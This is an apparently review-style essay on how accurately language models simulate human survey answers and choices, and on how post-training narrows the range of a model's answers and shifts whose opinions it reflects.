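Hu and colleagues conclude that models simulate stated opinions better than choices, and suggest that post-training makes models less likely to express conspiracy theories or Machiavellian views. The pattern has exceptions. The same five models scored between 44 and 71 on a second set of moral dilemmas, and GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on a test of right-wing authoritarianism where the other four scored below 30. Latin American opinions were hardly easier to simulate than choices between gambles. A safer conclusion seems to be that a good score on one survey is poor evidence of how well a model will do on another.

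Larger models scored higher, with each doubling in size adding roughly the same number of points. Across eight models, the score correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. The effect of post-training depended on how much people disagreed, as the next section explains. Extra reasoning before answering didn't consistently help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it could write out its reasoning first, while o4-mini gained about one point from more reasoning effort. In Moon and colleagues' noodle experiment, prompts for explicit reasoning made the match with human answers worse. Hu and colleagues suspect that reasoning makes a model more rational than the people it is imitating.

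Naming a group lowered the scores of all five models tested, by 1.3 to 4.6 points. Scores fell most, by 9.9 points, for groups defined by how often they practise their religion. They fell by about 5 points each for political ideology and religious affiliation, and by less than 2 for age and gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ strongly, so they regard these losses as an upper bound. The pattern is still awkward for anyone who wants to use a model to consult a religious community, because the losses are smallest for age and gender, where simulation is least needed.

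### Models released since

The top-scoring models in SimBench date from the first half of 2025. Tests of later models use different questions and measures, so their scores cannot be compared directly with SimBench's, but the tests still show whether the old problems persist.

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) ran twelve models through 30 tests. Progress looks slow, since the GPT-5 models averaged 59.9 out of 100 and the GPT-4.1 models 57.0. Smaller OpenAI models scored nearly four points higher than larger ones, contrary to SimBench's finding on size, and more reasoning again did not improve scores. The best score was 78.6 for attitudes and 67.1 for behaviour, which is consistent with the difference SimBench found between opinions and choices.

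Some models do reproduce the overall spread of human answers. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) had four models simulate people's mental-health symptoms and compared the variation in their answers with that of the real population. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini produced about half the human spread (ratios of 0.46 and 0.53), while the newer GLM-4.7 and Gemini-3-Flash matched it almost exactly (1.04 and 1.05). This is weak evidence of general progress because, according to the study, an arbitrary ranking of four models has a one-in-three chance of separating these two pairs cleanly. A model can also match the total spread and still make errors within groups.

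A newer model can be better than its predecessor at identifying the most common answer but worse at matching the overall distribution of answers. *Posterior Twins* (2026) tested five frontier models and its own simulation system for business decisions, TL-Twin Alpha, on 226 held-out examples. GPT-5.5 identified the most common answer slightly more often than its predecessor GPT-5.4 (76.2% against 74.9%), but its Wasserstein distance from the human distributions was much larger (3.99 against 2.59). TL-Twin Alpha had the lowest distance of the six systems but also the lowest accuracy, at 70.5%.

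The best recent results come from a much easier task, in which a model is given the national answer to a survey question and predicts how a particular group's answer differs from it. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, tested Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on this task after showing them a few worked examples. They predicted the correct direction for 82.9% and 80.9% of the differences that were larger than sampling noise. A statistical model based on how each group had differed from the nation on earlier questions was right for 76.8%. On a set of more recent surveys, the average total variation distance between the Claude models' predictions and the published group results was 0.037 to 0.039, compared with 0.051 for repeating the national figure. Imam sells a competing model, which did worse than Claude on these surveys, so he had no commercial reason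 to favour Claude.

These errors are much smaller than those in SimBench, mainly because the method starts from the national figure. That figure alone puts only about 5 answers in 100 in the wrong place, and the model removes about a quarter of that error. The method therefore works only where someone has already carried out a real national survey.

### Policy choices in Chile, France and Brazil

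A model can reproduce the percentage of a population that gives each answer and still be unable to predict who gave which answer. To test whether it can predict individuals' answers, researchers must compare each simulated answer with the answer of the person it is meant to simulate.

In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) tested language models using data from online platforms where people had chosen repeatedly between two policy proposals. They used 20 choices from each of 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians. For every choice, they gave the model the person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale, along with the same two proposals in the person's language, and the model replied "A" or "B". For the Chilean data, they tested nine openly available models from three families,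 each at three levels of randomness.

The models agreed with the matching Chilean on 51.0% to 57.1% of the choices, where tossing a coin would give 50%. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia then compared them with a rule that knows nothing about the individual. It gives every proposal i a popularity score s_i and predicts that people will choose i over j with probability

P(i over j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)).

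A rule with scores fitted to each participant's first 18 choices predicted the last two correctly 67.9% of the time. The models predicted the same choices with 53.0% to 61.4% accuracy, depending on the model, the order of the proposals and whether the prompt included the left–right position.

A predictor that used people's demographic details as well as the identity of the proposals reached 68.7%, less than one point more than popularity alone. The models' shortfall therefore came almost entirely from wrongly predicting which proposals Chileans like in general, rather than from failing to use such details to tell one Chilean from another. The popularity rule learned from the participants themselves, so a researcher with no Chilean data couldn't use it. But a researcher who had some would get better predictions by counting the choices than by asking any of these models.

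Fuentes-Jofre and Candia measured the spread of preferences by using a neural network to place every participant and proposal on a two-dimensional map, adjusting the positions to predict the participants' choices as well as possible. They made one map from the human choices and another from the model's, rotated and rescaled the second so that its proposals lined up with those on the first, and compared how widely the participants were scattered. In the main comparisons, the variance in the simulated participants' positions was 0.4% to 6.2% of the human variance in Chile, 8.6% to 10.5% in France and 2.5% to 4.3% in Brazil. When they redrew the maps 30 times from different starting points, the simulated variance was smaller than the human variance in all 270 comparisons.

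Some of this narrowing was inevitable. If two 40-year-old women place themselves at the same point on the scale and see the same two proposals, a model with its randomness turned off must give the same answer for both, although real people who fit that description often disagree. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia acknowledge that such short personas limit the variety of a model's answers. Their study does not show how much variety would still be missing if the personas were more detailed.

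The simulated people's choices also followed their political labels more closely than real people's choices did. A classifier given a person's choices and background could tell left from right 67.4% of the time for real participants and 92.5% of the time for those simulated by one model, Qwen3-32B. Yet this model's choices matched the real participants' only 52.3% of the time, and telling the models where people stood politically lowered agreement in all six comparisons in Chile.

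Labelling the political scale in the prompt helped explain the errors. The original prompt gave the position as a bare number. Adding that 1 meant extreme left and the top of the scale extreme right changed 28.1% of Qwen3-32B's choices in Chile, 20.5% in France and 22.4% in Brazil. In Chile, the correlation across proposals between the model's left-right differences and the real ones rose from −0.44 to 0.41. However, average agreement with individuals rose by only 3 to 4 points. In France and Brazil, agreement rose only when the proposals were shown in one order, and fell by about 6 points when they were shown in the other.

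The order of the proposals mattered for all three models tested for it. Swapping the proposals changed 12.3% to 31.2% of their choices across the three countries, although the policies were the same. Large commercial models might be more consistent, but the study tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters. Its participants were volunteers, not a representative sample of any country. Neither limitation accounts for the result of the comparison with the popularity rule, because the rule had to predict the same people's choices.

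### Predicting people from their other answers

A test based on the 2024 Taiwan Election and Democratization Study gave models much more information about each person than age, sex and politics. Three openly available models, with 27 to 120 billion parameters, received a respondent's answers to one set of questions and predicted the same person's answers to entirely different questions, a task researchers call *cross-survey transfer*. The models were right on 52% of the unseen questions. A random forest, a conventional statistical method that combines many decision trees, did about 6 percentage points better after training on other respondents from the same population.

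That is quite a small gap for models that had no such training. But the average combines very different results: 67% for attitudes to the parties and 23% for views on sovereignty, perhaps the most important question in Taiwanese politics. The random forest's predictions were also too uniform, which shows that the loss of variety is not unique to language models. Any method that always gives its best guess will return the most common answer too often.

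Individuals remain hard to predict, even with newer models. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models a person's questionnaire answers or writings and asked them to predict other, withheld answers. Accuracy averaged 39% to 42% across 29 areas of behaviour. A model trained for this task reached 50%, although its training had covered most of those areas. We can't compare these figures directly with the Taiwanese ones, because a question with five options is harder to predict than one with two.

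A model that got half of each person's answers right might still lose the connections between them. A study of taste in the arts tested for this using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which produced 554,940 simulated versions of respondents to the Survey of Public Participation in the Arts, an American survey. The simulated people liked far too many things. The links between their tastes, such as whether people who enjoy one kind of music also enjoy another, bore no resemblance to those in the real data. The models also made people's tastes too youthful for their age, linked taste to class in outdated ways, and caricatured differences by gender and race. A concert hall might still use the simulated answers to learn something about which events are popular, but not to decide which other events to advertise to its opera audience.

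### Choosing between two lives

Results for broad human preferences can be much better. For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to read pairs of short life stories and choose the life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers randomly varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work, and gave GPT-5.4 the same 21,270 pairs. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the adult population. GPT-5.4 made its choices before the results were published, so it couldn't have repeated them from its training data.

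The main result is that GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This is less impressive than it sounds because, as in the parking vote, a model that always gives the majority's answer will match more people than a randomly chosen person does. If 70% of people prefer the same life in every pair, such a model matches 70% of people's choices, while a randomly chosen person matches 58%. A model would then have to identify the favourite in only 70% of the pairs to predict choices as well as another person does. The comparison mostly shows that one person's preferences are a rather poor guide to those of others.

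Abdel Haq and colleagues used a second survey to show some respondents a pair they had already seen, which measured how often people contradict themselves. After separating this inconsistency from real differences in taste, they estimated that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of the pairs. They also estimated how much income people would give up for other good things. For longevity and avoiding hardship at work, the two features the researchers could measure precisely enough, the amounts implied by GPT-5.4's answers were within 50% of the human amounts.

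An error of up to 50% is easier to accept here than in an election forecast, because economists have great trouble pricing such things at all and the model had no human answers to copy. But the result concerns the typical American. Abdel Haq and colleagues say their study can't establish whether the model recovers the preferences of particular individuals, and they don't try to match the spread of human choices.

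### Agents built from interviews

The strongest evidence that a model can simulate individuals comes from Park and co-authors (2024), who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the interviews to a model. Imam reports that the simulated people, called agents, matched the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own when asked again, on the General Social Survey, an American survey of attitudes and behaviour.

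This does not mean that the agents gave the right answer 85% of the time. People change their answers when they take the same survey twice, whether because they have changed their minds, because they never had a firm opinion or because they clicked carelessly. It would be unfair to expect an agent to match a person better than the person does. Researchers therefore divide one figure by the other:

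normalised accuracy = (share of answers where the agent matches the person) / (share of answers the person repeats).

For example, if participants repeat 80% of their answers, an agent that matches 68% of all their answers has a normalised accuracy of 0.68/0.80 = 0.85. If they repeat only 60%, the agent needs to match just 51% for the same score.

An agent's normalised accuracy can exceed 100%. If someone is undecided about a policy and says yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time, whenever anyone asks, her answers on two occasions will match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). An agent that always says yes will match her 60% of the time, which gives it a normalised accuracy of 115% (60/52). A score of 85% therefore leaves more room for improvement than it appears to.

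The figure also needs to be compared with that of a simpler method. If always giving the country's most common answer matched 55% of the responses in the first example, that rule would have a normalised accuracy of 0.69 without any interviews. Only the difference between 0.69 and 0.85 would be due to what the agents knew about each person.

Even with these qualifications, an interview gives a model far more information than the three facts in the Chilean study, which plausibly explains much of the difference in results. The need for interviews also limits how useful the agents are. Researchers had to recruit and interview 1,052 people to simulate them, so the method saves no work on the first survey. It saves work later only if the agents can answer further questions in the participants' place. Imam adds that interviews of this kind are personal data under European law, with stricter protection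 when they touch on health, religion or politics.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Simulated people may also help researchers predict the results of an experiment. In a typical social-science experiment, one group of people reads a message and another does not. The difference between the groups' average answers afterwards is the *treatment effect*. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that simulation could let researchers try out large policy changes and study situations that real participants cannot experience.

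Hewitt and co-authors (2024) tested whether models can predict treatment effects. Moon and colleagues count this work among the studies in which models approximated the effects found in groups of real people, but they object that such studies judge models by averages and not by the variety of answers behind them. Averages may be enough for a researcher who wants to know which of ten messages is the most persuasive.

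They are not enough for judging how large an effect is by the usual standard. Psychologists often express an effect as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers:

d = (m₁ − m₂) / s.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Suppose a message moves people's average answer from 3.0 to 3.3 on a five-point scale, and the standard deviation is 1. Then d is 0.3. If a model predicts both averages perfectly but its simulated people answer so similarly that the standard deviation is only 0.2, d becomes 1.5, which is five times too large.

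Ye and colleagues compared simulated and real effect sizes (Cohen's d) for 25 effects from eight studies. The frontier models' average errors ranged from 1.25 to 3.9, which is bigger than what most psychologists would call a large effect. The model that Ye and colleagues had trained to reproduce human variation was off by 0.22 and got the direction of the effect right in 90.5% of cases.

Too little variation in simulated answers can also make a useless treatment seem to work. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, a difference of 0.06 on the five-point scale could easily be due to chance. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the same difference is statistically significant. Researchers can also generate as many simulated people as their budget allows, and with enough of them, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Simulations are therefore better suited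 to choosing which experiments to run than to deciding whether a treatment works.

### How a model can succeed and fail at once

These results look contradictory partly because the tests reward different behaviour. Suppose a country is split evenly between left and right, and 80% of the left and 40% of the right support a new policy. One model answers with a stereotype, giving yes for everyone on the left and no for everyone on the right. A second model simulates the population faithfully, answering yes for a random 80% of the left and 40% of the right.

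| | People | Stereotyping model | Faithful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall support | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Gap between left and right | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Individual answers it gets right | | 70% | 60% |

The stereotyping model is right about which side is more favourable, so it would do well in a test like Imam's that checks only the direction of group differences. But it makes the gap between the sides two and a half times its true size, as the frontier models exaggerated experimental effects, and it allows for no disagreement within either side. Yet it guesses more individual answers correctly than the faithful model, as did the model that always said "for" in the parking vote. It gets 70% right, which is the best anyone can do knowing only which side a person is on. Tuning a model to predict individuals from a few facts about them will therefore push it towards stereotypes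 and make it match the population less closely.

Only more information about each person can ease this conflict. If we also knew who would pay for the policy and who would benefit from it, we could guess better and rely less on chance. A two-hour interview provides that kind of information, which is one reason Park and co-authors could get good results for individuals while Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, with three facts per person, could not.

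Some of the failures have nothing to do with this conflict, because the models were wrong about the people themselves. A model that always picked the more popular proposal would have matched individual Chileans about 68% of the time, even though it would not have reproduced the variety in their answers. The models tested there fell well short of that. Stereotyping also doesn't explain why some of ChatGPT's regression estimates had the wrong sign, since a stereotype exaggerates a real difference and does not reverse it. GPT-5.4 may have done well on life stories because a preference for long, prosperous lives appears in so much human writing, whereas the ranking of 90 proposals from Chilean politics in 2019 does not.

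## Why does post-training narrow the range of answers?

When asked the same question many times, a base model gives varied answers, while a post-trained model tends to repeat itself. Earlier work found that models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the usual way of training on human feedback can cause this even when the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly.

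### Matching shares and maximising a score

A base model learns by predicting text, and the way developers score its predictions pushes it to copy the shares in that text. Suppose 60% of the writers who address some question give answer A and 40% give answer B. If the model assigns A a probability of q, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

The loss is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.673. At q = 0.98 it is 1.577, because the model has almost ruled out an answer that turns up 40% of the time. Text prediction therefore spreads probability over everything that occurs. (The shares are those of the text, which need not match those of any population.)

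Reward training begins with comparisons. The standard *Bradley–Terry model* uses the formula behind the popularity rule in the Chilean study, with a reward r(y) for each answer y in place of the popularity score:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If 60% of people prefer A, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so A's fitted reward is higher than B's by ln 1.5 = 0.405. This gap preserves the 60/40 split, but the split disappears in the next step, when the language model is trained to produce answers with a high reward. If training only maximises the average reward, the best policy is to answer A every time, since any B lowers the average. Xiao and colleagues point out that the same would happen with a split of 51 to 49.

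In practice, developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, to stop it exploiting flaws in the reward model. Let π₀ be the starting model's probabilities and π the new ones. Training then maximises

(average reward under π) − b · KL(π‖π₀),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and b sets the strength of the penalty. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the solution, which in this notation is

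π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/b) / Z,

with Z chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. One can check this by substitution: the quantity to maximise turns out to equal b ln Z − b · KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every π, and the second is at its highest, zero, only when π equals π*.

If there are two answers and 60% of people prefer A, training multiplies the model's odds of answering A by 1.5^(1/b). The table shows how often the trained model then answers A.

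| Penalty b | Starting model 50/50 | Starting model 60/40 | Starting model 20/80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 69% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 77% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99% | 94% |

With a starting model that answers 50/50, training with b = 1 reproduces the 60/40 split. Weakening the penalty to b = 0.1 raises the odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, which turns a modest majority into near-unanimity. Training also exaggerates the majority when the starting model already answers 60/40. With b = 1, training then counts the same majority twice, once from the text and once from the comparisons, and the result is 69/31.

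The same pattern holds when there are more answers to choose from. In the town from the section on measurement, 50% of people said traffic noise was "no problem", 20% said it was a "serious problem", and 30% gave a third answer. If the rewards reflect those shares and the starting model gives each answer equally often, a model trained with b = 0.1 says "no problem" 99.4% of the time and "serious problem" about once in 10,000 replies.

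Hu and colleagues explain the narrowing a little differently, by the direction of the divergence that training minimises. Text prediction minimises a divergence that penalises a model for leaving out anything that occurs. Reward training minimises the reverse divergence, KL(π‖π*), which lets a model concentrate on one popular answer and leave out the rest. They are right about this difference, but it matters only where training falls short of π*. A model flexible enough to reproduce π* will end up there under either divergence, and π* is already narrow when b is small.

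Even if 60% of people chose A only because it was better written, the model will still give the opinion in A 98% of the time.

### Pooling people who disagree

In the example so far, the reward model at least put the two answers in the right order, but with three answers it may not. Suppose 60% of people rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. Each cell below gives the share who prefer the answer on the left to the one at the top.

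| | over A | over B | over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

A would win a majority vote against each of the other answers. But *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons ranks answers by their average in the last column. This voting rule, called the *Borda count*, puts B first.

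Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these figures gives rewards of 0 for A, about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The fitted model therefore predicts that 58% of people will choose B over A, but 60% choose A. Reward training then exaggerates this error. If the language model starts out equally likely to give each answer, training with b = 0.1 makes it answer B about 95% of the time. Even with b = 1, it answers A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%, although 60% of people put A first and nobody put C first.

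A committee might reasonably pick B as a compromise, because it is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. But B is the wrong answer for a researcher who wants to know what most people would say.

The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons spread equally over all pairs. In practice, people usually compare answers that the model wrote, so some pairs come up much more often than others. If nearly all the comparisons were between A and B, A would come first. The ranking therefore depends on which answers the developers happened to pair, as well as on what people think of them.

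Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the 60% pretended to rank C above B, the averages would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A, their first choice, would win.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one reply to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students on low incomes. For the poorer minority, the information may decide whether they can afford to go. Because the comparisons don't capture this difference, the reward model learns to favour replies that leave the grant out. The researchers prove that no method can always use such comparisons alone, however many there are, to work out how much a reply benefits users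 on average.

Their remedy is a reward model that gives each reply a range of scores instead of a single one. They tested it on a dataset in which some people judged replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When they trained it on both kinds of judgment, the text of the replies accounted for 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% when trained on each kind alone. A developer could therefore detect the disagreement without knowing which criterion each person had used.

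How developers should respond is less clear. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer near the bottom of its range of possible scores, which cut the share of cases where the reward model preferred an unsafe reply from 25% to 13%. This is sensible for safety, but applying the same method to political opinions would penalise any view that some people love and others hate, narrowing the range of answers further.

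### Preference collapse and a proposed correction

Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case in which a model almost entirely ignores minority preferences. They show that other common penalties for moving away from the starting model have the same flaw. They also show that stopping training early does not remove it, because training optimizes for the wrong target.

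Their correction replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety. Training maximises the average of

r(y) − ln π(y),

where the average of −ln π(y) is the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how widely they are spread. The starting model has dropped out, and the solution is

π(y) = e^r(y) / Σ e^r(y′),

with the sum running over all possible answers. These are exactly the shares in the Bradley–Terry model, so a 60/40 preference produces 60/40 answers. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other bonus that depends only on π(y) has this property, apart from variants that add terms with no effect on the result.

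The correction works in theory, but in practice its bonus for variety encourages a language model to produce gibberish. The model chooses among tens of thousands of word fragments at every step, and nearly all the possible sequences are nonsense that the reward model was not trained to score. When Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, OPT-1.3B, this way, its perplexity (a measure on which natural text scores low) was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. They therefore applied the bonus only to responses that resemble natural language and heavily penalised the rest.

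This version reduced the divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (41%) and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B (about 29%). However, this measures agreement with a reward model, not with people. If the reward model wrongly ranks B above A, a perfect match preserves the error. Reward models also keep leanings from the language models they started as. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons. For "the greatest thing ever", one gave its highest score to "Love" and the other to "Freedom".

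No one would want the correction applied to every question. Xiao and colleagues require a match only for questions of opinion or taste. If an assistant also matched people on arithmetic, it would simulate them faithfully but get sums wrong as often as they do.

### Thirteen pairs of models

If this account is right, post-training should improve a model's predictions when people agree and worsen them when people are divided. Hu and colleagues tested this on SimBench with 13 pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version. They grouped the questions by the normalised entropy of the human answers (1 means the answers were evenly split across the options) and calculated how much post-training changed the score in each group.

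The correlation between the entropy of people's answers and the improvement from post-training was −0.94. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points where people largely agreed, made no difference at an entropy of about 0.8, and lowered scores above that. For a question with two answers, an entropy of 0.8 is a split of roughly 76 to 24. On this evidence, post-training makes a model worse at simulating opinion on two-answer questions when the split is closer than about three to one, as it is in most political controversies.

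The figure of −0.94 describes averages over groups of questions, and averaging removes most of the scatter. The relation is much looser for single questions, where a regression on dataset, model and entropy together explained only 17% of the variation in error.

Base models may also do well on divided questions partly because their answers are spread out by default. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models give nearly uniform answers, which will look accurate when people are evenly divided, even if the models have learned little about people's opinions. Wu and Bodhwani note more generally that a wide spread of predictions may reflect either real disagreement or unsupported uncertainty. Some of the spread that post-training removes may therefore be guesswork rather than information about minority opinion.

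Hu and colleagues also tried to separate the harm of post-training from its benefit. They estimated that post-training lowers the entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11 and that each unit of entropy adds 15.60 points, so the indirect effect of narrower predictions is −1.74 points (calculated before rounding). The direct effect was +6.46 points, which they attribute to a better grasp of instructions and personas. The total effect was +4.72 points.

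These numbers call for some caution because the calculation assumes extra entropy is worth the same on every question, while the main finding is that its value depends on how divided people are. The loss of 1.74 points is therefore an average over questions where narrowing helps and others where it harms.

A more serious problem is that Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from the base models but asked the post-trained models to write out percentages, so each pair differs in method as well as in training. When they also read token probabilities from several post-trained models, the scores were much lower, often far below zero. They report no written percentages from base models. Those would complete the comparison, but they are hard to get because a base model given instructions may just continue writing instructions.

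The difference in method probably hides some of the narrowing, because written percentages are usually more spread out than token probabilities. Using token probabilities throughout would have made the post-trained models' answers look even narrower. The direct effect is harder to interpret because it includes everything that changed except entropy. Part of the 6.46 points may come from asking for percentages rather than from the training, and the study cannot separate the two.

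Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that learning from comparisons is not the only part of post-training that can make simulations worse. They tested versions of the OLMo 2 models from successive stages of post-training. At all three sizes, the score fell after the first stage, in which the model only imitates example answers, although the change in method also affects this comparison. The next stage, which uses comparisons, raised the score of the two larger models (from 11.28 to 19.80 and from −20.54 to 9.42) and lowered that of the smallest. The models wrote out percentages both before and after this stage, so the method does not explain these changes. The overall score doesn't isolate the range of answers, but its rise in the larger models shows that training on comparisons can improve a simulation on balance.

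Further training does not always produce the same pattern. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on people's choices in a large collection of psychology experiments. Like a base model, it did better as human disagreement increased. It scored 8.54 overall, compared with 1.21 for the base model and 16.56 for the ordinary assistant version, which did best where people agreed. Training a model to predict what people do seems to preserve variety better than training it to give the answer they like best, though Centaur lacked much of the assistant's advantage on questions where people agree.

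### Opinions that disappear

Rewards affect all minority opinions in the same way, but developers also train models to avoid particular kinds of statement by including examples in which the correct reply to an offensive request is a refusal. In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral, using a base version and a post-trained version of each.

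Each prompt gave a persona, an attitude and the start of a reply. In one, a Democrat who dislikes Republicans is about to give an opinion of them. The personas covered gender, race, religion, sexuality and party, with favourite colour as a harmless control. Each model completed 450 prompts, and GPT-4o classified the 5,400 results. Its classifications agreed with human coders' about as well as the coders' agreed with one another.

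When given identical prompts, the base models moralised in about 1% of their replies and the post-trained models in about 40%. In two thirds of their replies, the post-trained models answered as an AI assistant rather than as the persona. Telling them to complete the sentence "without editorializing or responding as an AI assistant" reduced that share to almost a quarter but made outright refusals more common.

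Even with that instruction, the content differed. The opinion matched the attitude in the prompt in nearly 80% of the base models' replies and about 60% of the post-trained models'. A third of the prompts specified dislike, so about a third of the replies should have been negative. About a third of the base models' replies were, but only about 9% of the post-trained models' were. The two kinds of model differed most when the prompt specified dislike and behaved much more alike when the persona liked the group.

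A researcher who used such a model to study prejudice would find very little of it. The prompt stated what the persona thinks, so ignorance of the persona's views can't be the cause. The missing answers are all of one kind, so spreading probability more evenly wouldn't solve the problem. But this part of the study used simple prompts and models that are now old, and Lyman and colleagues did not search for the best wording. They also don't recommend base models for everything, because base models have trouble with complex tasks such as multiple-choice questions.

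### One long answer in place of many short ones

Some of the apparent loss of variety may come from measuring variety across replies rather than within each one. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) suggests that a post-trained model may put into one longer answer what a base model spreads over many short ones. The study classified the stance of each reply as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Lyman and colleagues summarise the finding as less diverse responses that contain more relevant information.

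Suppose a base model answers the question about guest parking 100 times, with 55 short replies in favour and 45 against. After post-training, the model writes 100 longer replies that each give the case for and against, so all of them fall into the category "both". The entropy across replies falls from 0.99 to 0, which looks like total collapse, even though every reader now sees both sides instead of one. In the terms Sorensen and colleagues introduced, the model has lost distributional pluralism and gained Overton pluralism.

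Replacing short answers with a long one seems good for someone who asks an assistant about a controversy, provided that the long answer includes the views the short ones expressed. But this change can't explain the results on SimBench, where the models had to divide 100% among fixed options. It doesn't explain the missing dislikes either, since a lecture on stereotypes is longer than "I dislike them" but does not contain that opinion.

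A test of whether an answer covers every view also doesn't show how many people hold each one. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a proposal for more car-free streets, where 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change. An answer that describes all three positions passes this test, and would still pass if the shares were 5%, 5% and 90%.

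## Whose preferences do aligned models reproduce when no group is named?

Post-training can make a model give much the same answer every time, but that answer depends on the training data and the developer's choices. If a model always answers that gun laws should be stricter, its answer matches the views of some Americans but not others. Researchers study whose views a model's answers match by asking it survey questions without naming any person or group, then comparing its answers with those of many populations.

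The match matters because people who ask an assistant for advice rarely begin by describing a population, so they get the default answer.

### From low-income moderates to educated liberals

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, widowed people and people over 65. The 1,498 questions came from 15 Pew Research Center polls. All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any of the models was. Most of the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

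The base models' answers were closest to those of people with low incomes and little education, moderates and some conservatives, and Protestants and Roman Catholics. The answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of liberals and of people who were well educated, well paid and not religious. One of these models, text-davinci-003, varied its answers so little that they were closer to the most common liberal answer than to the range of answers liberals give. Its approval of Joe Biden, for instance, was about 99%. The lean varied by topic, and on religion text-davinci-003 agreed most with conservatives.

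The finding about base models is doubtful because, as the section on measurement explained, it may mostly reflect how evenly each group's answers were spread. The finding about OpenAI's post-trained models is more solid, but it does not hold for every post-trained model. AI21's model trained on human feedback matched much the same groups as the base models did. One model is weak evidence, but it suggests that the lean came from something particular to OpenAI's training rather than from human feedback in general.

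Durmus and co-authors (2023) extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls. By default, the model they tested gave answers most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) found in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that post-training improved models' abilities in several languages but created disparities between dialects of English and between the opinions of different countries. In one test, the Starling reward model gave replies to the question "Where are you from?" higher scores when they named English-speaking Western countries than when they named countries in the Middle East and Africa.

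### How current models compare with Europeans

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) tested ten newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They used 47 questions on values and opinions from the 2023–2024 European Social Survey, which 50,116 people in 30 countries had answered. They asked each model every question 20 times in English and kept its most frequent answer.

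They scored each model against each individual. If a question has R options in order, and the person chose option a and the model option m, the score is

1 − |a − m| / R.

They averaged this over the questions, then over the people in each group. The table shows the gaps between some of the best- and worst-matched groups, averaged over the ten models. The last column converts each gap into steps on a five-option question.

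| Better matched | Worse matched | Gap in score | Steps out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in Sweden | People in Bulgaria | 0.090 | 0.45 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| People most comfortable on their household income | People least comfortable | 0.039 | 0.19 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 | 0.05 |

These gaps are small, with even the largest less than half a step per question, but their direction is broadly the same for models from the United States, France and China. The models agreed more with people who had more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs. They agreed less with religious people and with people who took no interest in politics. Age was an exception, as some models were closer to the young and others to the old.

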